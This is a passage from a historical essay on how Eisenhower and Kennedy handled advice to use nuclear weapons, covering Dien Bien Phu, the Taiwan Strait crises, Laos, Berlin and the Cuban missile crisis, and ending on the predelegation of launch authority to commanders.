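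The French formally asked for carrier aircraft on the night of 4 April. Eisenhower told Dulles by telephone that acting without Congress would be "completely unconstitutional and indefensible". The next day, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 192d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954), Eisenhower said there was "no possibility whatever" of the United States intervening alone. Dulles listed the conditions he had brought back from Congress: a coalition including the British Commonwealth countries, faster independence for the three Indochinese states, and a French promise not to pull out once the Americans came in.

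Dulles spent the rest of April trying to assemble the coalition. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, and Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, would not commit before the Geneva conference because they feared escalation would bring in China and start a third world war. The French wanted one large air strike to improve their bargaining position, not the long international war Dulles was offering.

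Historians disagree about why Eisenhower set these conditions. Some think he meant them to prevent intervention, knowing that nobody could meet them in time. Others think he would have intervened if the allies and Congress had agreed. *Eisenhower for Our Time* supports the second view and finds that he never definitely decided to stay out. In January he had mused about sending a few American pilots in unmarked planes, and in March he did not completely rule out a single air strike if it was almost certain to be decisive. Whatever he intended, the conditions gave London and Congress influence over nuclear use that they did not have under the president's sole authority, because he had told his advisers that he would not enter this war without their support.

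The Council returned to the subject on 29 April, with the garrison close to collapse. Harold Stassen, who ran the foreign aid program, proposed sending ground troops, alone if necessary. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting reproduces Eisenhower's later account, in which he replied that fighting one Asian war after another without allies would drain the country. If China openly joined in, he said, the United States could hardly avoid considering a strike on "the head instead of the tail of the snake". He therefore refused to fight alone in Indochina partly because he believed such a war would lead to a much bigger one with China.

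### The "new weapon" of 29 April

The National Security Council's Planning Board, a staff committee that prepared papers for the Council, met later the same day. Robert Cutler described the discussion to the under secretary of state in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs*. He wrote that the board considered whether to decide now on using "new weapons", meaning atomic bombs, if the United States intervened. It asked whether one bomb, dropped on the Viet Minh reserves behind Dien Bien Phu, would be decisive. It also asked whether the United States could lend France a bomb, whether French airmen could drop it properly, and whether the French government would dare.

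One view was that using the bomb in Vietnam would deter China from retaliating, while holding it back would suggest that the Americans were afraid to use their one great advantage. But the board wondered whether talk of atomic weapons would frighten off the countries Dulles was trying to recruit, and whether Britain and France might try to close American air bases on their soil. Cutler's paper contains questions and opinions but no recommendation.

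Cutler put these points to Eisenhower and Vice President Nixon the next morning. They thought the coalition should form without any announcement about atomic weapons, although its members would certainly ask about them. They doubted that an atomic bomb could be effective in the jungle around Dien Bien Phu and expected more from well-flown strikes with ordinary bombs and napalm. They also said that the United States had never given France any of the new weapons, and that if the French wanted some for possible use, "we might give them a few". Someone wrote "question of law" in the margin beside this remark.

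Nixon's memoirs, which the editors quote in a footnote to Cutler's paper, give a different version. In it, Eisenhower told Cutler that he certainly did not think the United States could use the atom bomb "unilaterally", and agreed with Nixon that they need not mention it to anybody before the allies had accepted united action. Nixon did not mention giving bombs to France, but Cutler wrote his account the same day, so it is the better evidence on that point. In both versions, Eisenhower set the idea aside for practical reasons and did not rule it out on principle.

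Eisenhower's own White House staff brought him the idea of an atomic strike, after the army's most senior general had shelved a similar proposal from his officers. Lending bombs to France would have weakened the president's control, because the French government would have decided whether to drop them.

A French account suggests that Dulles had already offered France atomic bombs. Dillon (1954), in *The Ambassador in France (Dillon) to the Department of State*, reported in August that a senior French official, Margerie, had complained that a draft American statement on Indochina left out the offer. Dulles had made it to Georges Bidault, the French foreign minister, during a private talk in Paris in April. An American diplomat asked whether Dulles had merely speculated about using such bombs, and Margerie said no. Bidault had been upset because he thought the bombs would do no good tactically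 and the West would lose all its support in Asia. In his memoirs, published in English in 1967, Bidault wrote that Dulles had offered two bombs.

The story is secondhand, and Dillon described Bidault as ill and bitter. The American embassy also suspected that Bidault might want credit for preventing a nuclear strike. Cutler's memorandum makes the story somewhat more believable, since it shows that the president was willing to discuss the same thing about a week later. If Dulles did make the offer, Bidault turned it down at a time when he was begging for American bombers.

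Dien Bien Phu fell on 7 May 1954.

### Did Eisenhower say "You boys must be crazy"?

Many accounts give Eisenhower a much more dramatic answer to Cutler. He supposedly said "You boys must be crazy", and that the United States could not use "those awful things" against Asians twice in ten years. The National Park Service's *The Problem of Massive Retaliation* still presents the remark as fact. The same page wrongly calls Radford the chairman of the National Security Council.

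The quotation comes from the historian Stephen Ambrose, whose two-volume biography of Eisenhower is still a standard work. Chernus explains in *Ambrose on Eisenhower* that Ambrose supported many of Eisenhower's reported opinions with only the note "Interview with DDE". Tim Rives, the deputy director of the Eisenhower library, later compared Ambrose's claims with the former president's appointment records. He found three meetings, totaling less than five hours, and the two men were never alone together. The NZ Herald reported that on seven dates when Ambrose claimed to have interviewed Eisenhower for an earlier book, the records put Eisenhower elsewhere or in meetings with other people. In *Stephen Ambrose, Another Historian in Trouble*, Wiener cites a *New Yorker* writer's observation that as Ambrose's notes became vaguer, the interviews supposedly covered more subjects, including Dien Bien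 Phu.

Ambrose's son defended him in the History News Network's *Eisenhower and My Father, Stephen Ambrose*, arguing that one exaggeration to a group of high school students should not be the measure of a long career. That may be fair to Ambrose, but it does not supply a record of the interview. Chernus accepts that Eisenhower might have spoken this way but concludes there is no longer any good reason to believe he did.

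Cutler and Nixon both attended the meeting on 30 April, and neither recorded any outrage from Eisenhower, which is a further reason to doubt the quotation. The quotation matters because it makes his answer a moral refusal, and the clearest statement of a nuclear taboo by any president of the period. The other evidence shows that he worried about allies and Congress, doubted that atomic bombs would work in the jungle, and was open to giving a few to France.

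### The first Taiwan Strait crisis, 1954–1955

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, who had lost the Chinese civil war in 1949, held Taiwan and some small islands near the mainland coast. The most important of these islands were Quemoy and Matsu, now usually spelled Jinmen and Mazu. The Nationalists used them to harass the mainland, and Eisenhower encouraged this after 1953. In the fall of 1954 the communist government began military action against the islands.

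*Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* (Kulacki, 2020) uses Chinese, Soviet and American archives to reconstruct the Taiwan Strait crisis. The Eisenhower administration went much further towards nuclear use than it had over Dien Bien Phu. The Joint Chiefs chose targets and positioned weapons. Officials in the State Department and on the National Security Council accepted that the United States would have to use nuclear weapons if China seemed about to invade Taiwan or the nearby Pescadores islands. Eisenhower sought and received Chiang's consent to use them. Nixon and Dulles threatened China in public, and Eisenhower backed them up, saying that such weapons could be used "just exactly as you would a bullet".

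American officials believed for years that these threats had saved Taiwan. The archives suggest that China had no plans to invade at the time, since it lacked the ships and aircraft. Mao Zedong's government was also prepared to suffer a nuclear attack rather than give in to demands it could not accept. Kulacki finds that Eisenhower was also wrong to think he could use nuclear weapons against China without much risk of Soviet retaliation. The crisis eased in the spring of 1955, after Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, offered to negotiate.

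Advice to use nuclear weapons received very little screening in this crisis. Eisenhower, his secretary of state and the Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, and all of them misread what China wanted. A rival adviser could have helped only by questioning the intelligence, which nobody with enough influence did.

### 1958: the Chiefs ask again

By the summer of 1958 Chiang had put more than 100,000 troops on the offshore islands, against Eisenhower's advice. Eisenhower suspected him of trying to drag the United States into a war. On 14 August the president told the National Security Council that the islands had no strategic value. The next day the Joint Chiefs met State Department officials, and both groups agreed that losing the islands would lead to attacks on Taiwan. The Chiefs said that defeating an assault or a long blockade would require nuclear bombing of bases on the mainland. On 23 August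 Chinese artillery began shelling Quemoy very heavily.

Declassified air force histories, which the research organization National Security Archive (2008) obtained through a lawsuit, describe the plan. In one, the air force historian Bernard Nalty wrote that if China blockaded the islands, the air force would begin by dropping several bombs of 10 to 15 kilotons on airfields at Amoy (now Xiamen), the port opposite Quemoy. Strategic Air Command put aircraft in the Pacific on alert for the mission.

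Twining, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described to Dulles a version of the plan with slightly smaller weapons. The first attack would hit five coastal airfields with bombs of 7 to 10 kilotons, which would explode in the air and, he said, leave virtually no fallout. If China kept fighting, the United States might have to launch nuclear attacks as far north as Shanghai. Twining accepted that the communists might then retaliate with nuclear weapons against Taiwan, Okinawa and perhaps other places.

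Eisenhower narrowed the Chiefs' authority in stages. Shortly after the bombardment began, Twining showed him a draft order to the American commander on Taiwan with a paragraph on the possible use of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower approved the order but had it reworded to require that the matter come back to him before any such use. The reference to atomic strikes was removed at a second White House meeting on 29 August. The Chiefs cabled the Pacific commander that they did not expect to use atomic weapons even if China launched an assault on the islands. American forces would go further only if China extended the battle into international waters near Taiwan and the Pescadores, and nuclear use would still need the president's specific authority.

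Air force leaders had expected to start with nuclear weapons and were astounded by the order to plan first for conventional bombing. Nalty attributed the order to the "inherent disadvantages" of atomic strikes. Fallout would kill civilians on Nationalist territory as well as in China, and the other side might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Twining continued to press for nuclear use. On 2 September he told Dulles that if China launched an all-out assault, American forces would have to hit the shore batteries and airfields with small atomic weapons, and that every Defense Department study had found this to be the only way. General Maxwell Taylor, the army chief of staff, said that conventional fire and napalm could harass the Chinese guns severely but only nuclear weapons could eliminate them. Taylor's predecessor had been the firmest opponent of a strike four years earlier. Admiral Arleigh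 Burke, the navy chief, thought the 85,000 defenders of Quemoy could hold out for a while. The officers and Dulles therefore agreed that American forces would not need authority to use nuclear weapons as soon as an attack began, but would eventually need it against a determined enemy.

The American ambassador in Tokyo had warned that nuclear use might force the Japanese government to demand the withdrawal of American forces. Dulles asked whether it was right to rely on nuclear weapons at all if the reaction would be so hostile that the United States would hold back from using them. Burke replied that communists had inspired the Japanese opposition, and that a country unwilling to use nuclear weapons could lose the whole world within ten years. Twining said he did not understand the public's horror of nuclear weapons.

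Gerard Smith, the head of policy planning at the State Department, gave Dulles a stronger argument two days later. In the current national intelligence estimate, the US intelligence agencies agreed that the United States would run a "grave risk" of retaliation in kind if it used nuclear weapons against local aggression in the Far East. Smith expected that if the bombing spread to Shanghai, Nanjing and Guangzhou, as the plan allowed, China and the Soviet Union would feel compelled to launch nuclear attacks on at least Taiwan and the US Seventh Fleet. The United States would then have to accept defeat or begin a general war. He thought the Chiefs had treated these consequences too lightly. He wanted the Pentagon to look again for a conventional defense of the islands, and Chiang to leave them if it could not find one.

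That September, two letters to Eisenhower from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, supported the estimate. In the second, Khrushchev warned that anyone who attacked China with atomic weapons would immediately be attacked with them in return.

### "A few hours" without nuclear weapons

Eisenhower had told the armed forces to begin with conventional weapons, but they had very few. Morton Halperin, a defense analyst, wrote a long secret study of the crisis in 1966 for RAND, a research contractor to the US government. He said in an interview with the National Security Archive (2021) that the administration had taken to calling nuclear weapons "conventional" and non-nuclear ones "obsolete iron bombs". He said the forces in the strait had nuclear weapons on board and had equipped and trained only for nuclear war, and that the Joint Chiefs kept reminding the president that these forces could fight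 for only a few hours without using nuclear weapons.

The air force had known about the problem for years. During the first crisis, the U.S. Air Force's *Capabilities of Entire USAF Considering Atomic vs H.E. Weapons* (1955) reported that a B-47, its main jet bomber, could carry only four ordinary bombs of 500 or 1,000 pounds. Modifying each aircraft to carry twenty-one would take about 1,100 man-hours. By 1958 the air force had stopped developing new high-explosive weapons.

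This shortage could have made the president's veto meaningless in practice. Eisenhower formally kept full control, but he had authorized the military to resist an invasion of Quemoy. If Chinese troops had landed, American aircraft had attacked them, and the conventional bombs had run out that evening, the Chiefs would have asked for nuclear authority while American forces were in combat and had nothing else to fight with. Eisenhower could still have refused, but only by accepting the defeat of forces he had just sent into battle. His earlier decision to intervene, which he made without consulting Congress, would have mattered most.

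The Chiefs had a motive to exaggerate, because they favored nuclear use and a warning that a conventional attack could last only a few hours strengthened their case. But other air force histories support what they said about supplies. One, written in 1962, describes shortages of conventional bombs and much anxiety among commanders in the Pacific about whether a conventional attack could succeed. Another quotes an air division commander on "major deficiencies" in the people and equipment needed to handle such bombs. Even so, the services rewrote their plans, and the navy helped the Nationalists supply Quemoy without using nuclear weapons. The forces were able to protect ships even though they could not have bombed the mainland for long.

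### What kept the 1958 crisis from going nuclear?

Halperin believes that Eisenhower was ready to use the bomb. In the shorter version of his study, published by the National Security Archive, he judged that the United States "came fairly close to using tactical nuclear weapons". Other officials had little doubt that Eisenhower was prepared to use them, because of the discussions he joined and the memoranda he signed. In Halperin's view, only China's decision to reduce the bombardment and not to invade prevented a nuclear war. He added that nobody is certain why Mao made that decision.

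According to Kulacki, the danger was greatest in the spring of 1955, before Eisenhower understood what had caused the crisis. Kulacki writes that Eisenhower withdrew the preparations for nuclear use in 1958, and that his willingness to negotiate allowed him to avoid escalation and settle the dispute.

Chinese and Soviet records fill a gap in Halperin's account by showing that early in September 1958 Mao and Zhou told the Soviet foreign minister they did not intend to occupy the offshore islands or Taiwan. They wanted to use military pressure to make Chiang withdraw, and they were taking care to avoid American casualties. Halperin is therefore right that the restraint came from China, but an invasion was much less likely than Washington supposed, so the risk of nuclear war was also lower.

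The two disagree more seriously about Eisenhower. The cable of 29 August supports Kulacki's account, because it told the Pacific commander not to expect atomic weapons even in a full assault on the islands. But "withdrew" is a little too strong, because the cable left open what would happen if the fighting spread towards Taiwan, and four days later Dulles and the Chiefs still assumed that they would eventually need nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's order delayed any use of nuclear weapons, and in 1958 that was enough, because China offered to resume talks on 6 September and the supply convoys then showed Beijing that it could not starve out the garrison.

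Air force leaders had opposed preparing for limited wars, but the 1958 crisis led them to start developing high-explosive weapons again and to build up overseas stocks for non-nuclear war. Nalty concluded that the services had to expect "tight controls" from civilian leaders in an emergency.

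## What did Kennedy do with the advice he received on Laos, Berlin and Cuba?

John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961 and faced crises over Laos, Berlin and Cuba within two years. Some of his advisers proposed or accepted using nuclear weapons in the first two. In October 1962, the Joint Chiefs urged a conventional attack on Cuba, not knowing that Soviet troops there had nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

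Kennedy trusted the Chiefs less after April 1961, when Fidel Castro's forces defeated Cuban exiles whom the CIA had landed at the Bay of Pigs. He partly blamed the Chiefs for the defeat, which came just as the fighting in Laos reached its worst point.

### Laos, 1961

In Laos the United States supported a right-wing government against the communist Pathet Lao, which had Soviet supplies and North Vietnamese advisers. The Chiefs' early proposals were conventional. In the spring, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, they wanted up to six armed helicopters, money for nearly 6,000 more Laotian troops and a reserve of two Thai regiments. They had already asked for bombing raids on the Plain of Jars, a Pathet Lao stronghold.

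At his first meeting with the Joint Chiefs as a body, in January, Kennedy had asked how many American troops could reach the area in thirty days and what the other side could do in response. They answered that the United States could send 69,000 men, while North Vietnam and China could commit 156,000 men and 465 Chinese jets, according to Walter Poole's official Joint Chiefs of Staff history of 1961–1964. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman, told Kennedy the figures were less alarming than they looked, because North Vietnam could not send its whole army.

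By late April the Laotian army was close to collapse. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy*, written by national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, records that on 26 April Kennedy's advisers generally agreed that a large war in Laos would be unjustified even if the country fell. But Kennedy refused to rule out American intervention, because the threat of it was the only means left of pressing for a cease-fire.

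Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, questioned the service chiefs the next morning. They told him that about 1,000 men a day could land at the capital, Vientiane, if the enemy did not cut off the airfield. The navy and air force chiefs favored intervening with regional allies, while the army and marine chiefs opposed it. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the navy chief, then told congressional leaders that the United States would either lose Southeast Asia or fight a long, hard war that would include nuclear weapons. The senators who spoke opposed intervening.

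Nuclear use came up again at the National Security Council on 29 April. General George Decker, the army chief, said the United States could not win a conventional war in Southeast Asia, the same premise that had led him to oppose intervention two days earlier. He said that if the United States went in, it should go in to win, which meant bombing Hanoi and China and "maybe even using nuclear weapons". General Curtis LeMay, speaking for the air force, thought air power alone would be enough and that it was better to fight China before it had its own bomb.

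The clearest written recommendation came from a civilian, McNamara. On 1 May he circulated a draft that advised sending troops into southern Laos and, if North Vietnam and China intervened, using nuclear weapons where necessary to avoid defeat. A revised version the next day called uncontrolled escalation "very unlikely". It assumed that Moscow could closely control events in the Far East, which Poole considers questionable.

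McNamara then asked each chief to write down his views that afternoon, and the answers differed widely. Burke wanted troops in Thailand and South Vietnam at once and in Laos within 48 hours. Decker neither endorsed nor opposed intervention. General Thomas White of the air force would have bombed Hanoi if lesser strikes failed, accepting that war with China would probably follow. Kennedy met the Council later that day with all the chiefs present, and the Office of the Historian records only that he told them to continue planning. Within hours Washington heard that the Soviets had told the Pathet Lao to arrange a cease-fire.

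Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, asked the most useful question, which was whether the United States could fight North Vietnam and China without nuclear weapons. The Joint Staff first answered that the United States could counter a Chinese intervention by cutting the supply routes out of China. White was dissatisfied and rewrote the paper. On 12 May the Chiefs told McNamara that the United States could fight a full conventional war in Laos and North Vietnam, but not against China. Several of them had been recommending steps they expected to bring China into the war, so their advice had depended on using nuclear weapons.

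Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, writes that Kennedy rejected intervention, against most of his advisers, as soon as he realized that American troops would be outnumbered and that the Chiefs would count on nuclear weapons to compensate. Bundy's record supports this only in part. Kennedy's advisers opposed a large war on 26 April, but several came to favor intervention in the following days. Kennedy never formally rejected it, and in May he was still telling them that he had not ruled it out. He told his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen that without the Bay of Pigs, "we'd be in Laos by now".

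### The July 1961 briefing

West Berlin was an enclave 110 miles inside East Germany, with American, British and French garrisons. In June 1961 Khrushchev told Kennedy in Vienna that by December he would sign a treaty giving East Germany control of the routes into the city. Before the meeting, the Chiefs had assured Kennedy that he spoke from "decisive military superiority". Afterward they asked him to decide early that he would go to general war if necessary to keep American rights in Berlin. As an alternative, they suggested using nuclear weapons against purely military targets to show how serious the United States was.

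Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, gave Kennedy a similar plan. If East Germany closed the road and the Soviets interfered with an airlift, the army would send a battalion up the autobahn, then a division, then seven divisions. After a week or two of fighting, when the seven divisions faced defeat, the United States would have to use nuclear weapons to save them.

On 20 July 1961 Kennedy and the National Security Council heard a briefing on a possible nuclear war in late 1963. An aide to the vice president took notes, which The American Prospect first published in *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994). The article interprets the notes as an assessment of plans for an American first strike, timed for a period when the United States would have far more missiles than the Soviet Union.

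Later evidence makes that reading doubtful. The National Security Archive's *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked* (2014) published parts of the report behind the briefing. The report describes a surprise Soviet attack that would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans outright, and an American response that within a month would kill about 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China. The subcommittee that wrote it produced a series of such reports over several years. The early ones projected that the United States would prevail in a nuclear war, but the last described a stalemate.

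Kennedy himself raised the subject of an American first strike. According to the notes, he asked whether anyone had assessed the damage a preemptive attack would do to the Soviet Union, and what would happen if the United States launched one in the winter of 1962. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, said it would be much less effective then because fewer missiles would be ready. Kennedy told everyone present not to reveal even the subject of the meeting. Possibly after this briefing, he said to Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race." The notes do not show whether he asked about a first strike because he was considering one or because he wanted to know what his officers were planning.

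### Kaysen's limited first strike

If war had come over Berlin, Kennedy would have had only one prepared nuclear plan, SIOP-62. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports estimates that the plan would have killed 108 million Soviets, 2.3 million people in Poland, and 104 million in China, which had no part in the dispute.

Carl Kaysen, an economist on Bundy's staff, wrote an alternative. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961) describes him as a Harvard professor who had worked at the White House for about a month and was said to have considerable influence. His paper of 5 September went to General Maxwell Taylor, then Kennedy's military adviser. A summary prepared for Taylor two days later, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), outlines a small, well-coordinated surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could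 reach the United States. Bombers would strike 88 aiming points at bomber bases, staging fields and the few known missile sites, and would avoid cities. Kaysen estimated Soviet deaths at under a million, probably not much above 500,000.

The number of American deaths was much less certain, because it depended on how many Soviet weapons survived. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who interviewed several of the officials involved, gives estimates from two or three million to 15 million. In Kaplan's account, Sorensen called Kaysen crazy. Marcus Raskin, another member of the White House staff, asked how he and his colleagues were any better than the engineers who had built the railway tracks for the Nazi death trains. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, objected on practical grounds, because the few Soviet missiles that survived might hit New York or Washington.

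Kaysen wanted to give the president a less terrible option than SIOP-62. But a first strike projected to cause half a million deaths was also easier to choose than one projected to cause 200 million, and the lower figure held only if the attack achieved surprise and the Soviets then spared American cities. The National Security Archive, introducing the documents behind Kaplan's account, says that Kennedy knew of the plan but was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons. But at a meeting on 20 September, according to the State Department's record, he heard General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, argue that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first.

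Kennedy put more effort into the conventional side. On 8 September he sent the Pentagon eight questions that Taylor had drafted, including whether thirty divisions could defend Western Europe against a massive conventional attack and whether sending more troops would make the Soviets take the United States more seriously or less. The Chiefs disagreed, which a single agreed answer would have hidden. Lemnitzer thought thirty divisions could hold for a "significant" time, and Decker agreed. The navy, air force and marine chiefs thought they could not hold for long, and that Moscow would take large reinforcements as a sign that the United States was reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

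General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, told Kennedy in October that his plans for a step-by-step response were "completely unrealistic". He wanted to begin with small probes and move to limited action, with nuclear weapons if necessary. On 20 October Kennedy approved a sequence of steps anyway. It began with a platoon on the autobahn and fighter escorts, then moved to mobilization, an embargo and larger conventional operations. Nobody had to carry it out, because Khrushchev had dropped his deadline three days earlier.

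### Cuba: the first day

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba, a month after the missiles had begun arriving. JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) records that a CIA official told Kennedy no U-2 had photographed Cuba between 29 August and 14 October, partly because of bad weather and partly to avoid provoking the island's air defenses. The Chiefs' official history lists one flight on 5 September, but only over the eastern end of the island.

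When the Chiefs first met on the crisis, on 16 October, they quickly agreed on a surprise air attack followed by preparations for an invasion. Kennedy was thinking along similar lines. On the White House tape of that day's first meeting, he says the United States is certainly going to take out the missiles. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* (Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues) describes how the Pentagon then studied a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department looked for ways to act without surprising the allies.

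Kennedy was drawn to a strike on the missile sites alone. McNamara told the Chiefs that he preferred open surveillance and a blockade of weapons, because going straight to military action might trigger a Soviet response. The Chiefs preferred no military action to a strike on the missile sites alone, because it would leave Soviet and Cuban aircraft free to hit back at the United States. That evening McNamara asked them to work out what five options would require, from hitting the missiles and warhead stores to preparing the way for an invasion. The Joint Staff worked overnight and estimated that the smallest strike would take 52 sorties, or flights by single aircraft, and the largest 2,002.

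These figures left out the flights needed to suppress air defenses and photograph the results. Taylor, who had replaced Lemnitzer as chairman on 1 October, was furious when the staff raised the figures several days later, because the White House had already seen the lower ones. By 21 October the general who would command the attack was saying that even a strike on the missile sites alone would take 250 sorties. He also told Kennedy that the Americans had located only 30 of the 48 missiles they believed were in Cuba. Taylor could promise to destroy no more than 90 percent of the missiles they had found.

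### The Chiefs meet Kennedy, 19 October

The Chiefs met Kennedy for 45 minutes on the morning of 19 October. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19* show that they already knew White House opinion was moving toward a blockade. They recommended a surprise attack on a wide range of military targets, continued surveillance and a complete blockade. Taylor supported only preparations for an invasion, while the service chiefs thought the United States would almost certainly have to occupy the island. None of them proposed using nuclear weapons.

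Kennedy objected mainly that an attack on Cuba would give the Soviets an excuse to take Berlin, and that the allies, who cared little about Cuba, would blame the United States. Taylor replied that failing to act in Cuba would make American promises about Berlin less believable. According to the History News Network account, LeMay, now the air force chief, said the Soviets would push hard on Berlin only if the United States did nothing about Cuba. When Kennedy asked what reprisal he expected after an attack, LeMay said he expected none, as long as Kennedy told Khrushchev again that the United States would fight for Berlin.

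On October 19, 1962, LeMay said that a blockade would lead "right into war" and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich" (Naftali, Zelikow and May 2001, *Friday, October 19, 1962*). He also said that Kennedy was in a pretty bad fix, and Kennedy answered that LeMay was in it with him.

LeMay was wrong about the blockade, but he may have been right that the Soviets would not retaliate in Berlin. Poole finds no evidence that Soviet leaders prepared any reprisal there, and concludes that they thought only about moves in the Caribbean. Almost all of Kennedy's civilian advisers, including the State Department's experts on the Soviet Union, had expected a reprisal in Berlin.

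### Two teams and six days

Later that day the advisers split into two groups at the State Department. One drafted a plan for a surprise air strike and the other for a blockade. They then exchanged papers and criticized each other's work, an arrangement close to what political scientists later called multiple advocacy. The split was not between civilians and soldiers. Bundy, Acheson and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, worked on the strike with Taylor. The navy and marine chiefs worked on the blockade, although Admiral George Anderson, the navy chief, protested that a blockade would lock the barn door after the horse had gone.

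The air strike plan changed in response to this criticism. Robert Kennedy had compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and Taylor got the Chiefs to accept a short delay so that the United States could warn its main allies. By late afternoon the plan included a public announcement that the missiles had been found, notices to five allied governments, and a message telling Khrushchev how limited the operation was and offering a summit. The blockade proposal changed too. On 20 October several of its supporters wanted to follow it with an air strike if the Soviets did not comply, while McNamara wanted to use it to open negotiations. President Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered preparations for both a strike and an invasion.

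"This was not one of our better days," Taylor told the Chiefs afterward. He said he had assured Kennedy that they opposed the decision but would back him completely.

Secrecy made these six days possible. Kennedy kept to his public schedule, including campaign trips to Connecticut and the Midwest, so that the press and the Soviets wouldn't suspect anything. When he briefed congressional leaders on 22 October, just before announcing the blockade on television, several senators demanded stronger action. If the news had leaked on the first day, that pressure would have reached him while he still favored an air strike. He didn't formally name his group of advisers the Executive Committee of the National Security Council until 22 October, after it had done its most important work.

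The United States had nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, in Turkey and Italy, and Kennedy also asked whether anyone there might fire them without his permission if the Soviets attacked the bases. Locks on such weapons were still a new idea. The Chiefs considered the question remote from reality, but the next day Washington told Norstad to destroy or disable the missiles if there was a danger of unauthorized firing.

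### 27 October

The blockade kept further missiles out of Cuba but did not remove those already there. On Saturday 27 October the Chiefs recommended a full air attack by Monday and an invasion seven days later, unless there was "irrefutable evidence" that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles. When Taylor read the recommendation to the Executive Committee, Robert Kennedy said, "Well, I'm surprised," and the others laughed.

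That afternoon the Chiefs learned that a U-2 had been shot down over Cuba and its pilot killed. Four days earlier the committee had planned to answer such a loss by attacking the missile battery responsible. Taylor asked the Chiefs whether to do so now. LeMay and General Earle Wheeler of the army said no, because a single strike would gain little and invite retaliation. The Chiefs still wanted the full attack. Kennedy ordered neither attack. That evening he sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador that the Soviet missiles had to leave Cuba, and that the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey would probably be gone within four or five months. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

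### Castro's advice to Khrushchev

Khrushchev had also received advice about using nuclear weapons. In a letter dated 26 October, Castro wrote that he expected an American attack within one to three days, more likely an air strike than an invasion. If the Americans did invade to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. He said an invasion would be the moment to eliminate that danger forever, "however harsh and terrible the solution".

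In his main reply, on 30 October, Khrushchev treated this as a proposal for a first strike on the United States and called it incorrect. He wrote that it would have started a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would have burned first. Castro answered that he had meant the Soviet Union should not wait for a nuclear blow once an invasion had begun, and that he had not asked for an unprovoked attack.

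Khrushchev could easily refuse this advice because he had already chosen another course. On 25 October, the day before Castro's letter, his colleagues had approved an offer to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. The advice would have been harder to refuse if the Americans had invaded, because Soviet troops would have been under attack. The American Chiefs were recommending an invasion that weekend.

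### The weapons Washington did not know about

On 4 October the Soviet ship *Indigirka* had brought warheads to Cuba for the medium-range missiles. It also carried 80 warheads for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for battlefield rockets called Lunas, and six bombs for light aircraft. American intelligence greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island and did not know these tactical warheads were there. Officials in Washington learned of them only in 1992, from a retired Soviet general.

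American photographs revealed Luna launchers during the last days of the crisis, and the Chiefs took them into account on 27 October but still recommended invading. Two days later, after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles, Kennedy asked how the advanced Soviet equipment would affect an invasion. Taylor assured him in writing that the plan was adequate and that American forces could respond at once with overwhelming force if the enemy was "foolhardy" enough to use nuclear weapons. An invasion a week earlier would have gone ahead on the same assumption.

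After six days of argument, Kennedy had learned that the small, clean air strike he first wanted was not possible, and that any larger one would probably lead to an invasion. He could not have learned about the tactical warheads in Cuba by asking more questions in Washington, because nobody he could ask knew they were there. He held back largely because he feared a Soviet move against Berlin, though historians have found no evidence that the Soviets were preparing one.

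## How did nuclear plans and standing orders run ahead of the president?

While Kennedy was deciding what to do about Berlin and Cuba, several American commanders had secret permission to use nuclear weapons without asking him. Eisenhower had given it to them in 1959, and Kennedy left it in place. In 1968, officers in the Pacific wrote a plan for nuclear strikes in Vietnam before anyone told Lyndon Johnson they were working on one. In both cases, no adviser had recommended using the bomb in a crisis, so the president had no proposal to turn down.

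### Eisenhower's advance permission

Predelegation began with air defense, because Soviet bombers heading for American cities would leave little time to find the president. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Eisenhower approved instructions in late 1956 that let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against a bomber attack on American territory. He also worried that a surprise attack on Washington might kill everyone entitled to order a response. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands in late 1959.

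A commander's authority depended on the kind of attack. Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president against approaching bombers, or submarines about to launch missiles, but only in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. The National Security Archive's account of these terms is based partly on a summary that McGeorge Bundy wrote for Johnson in 1964. Eisenhower considered such use "a very much less serious matter" than nuclear use near civilians.

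If Soviet forces attacked American troops abroad, their commander first had to make every effort consistent with saving the command to reach the president. If those efforts failed, the commander could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces but not against Soviet territory. The head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on the Soviet Union only if Soviet strategic forces had attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president.

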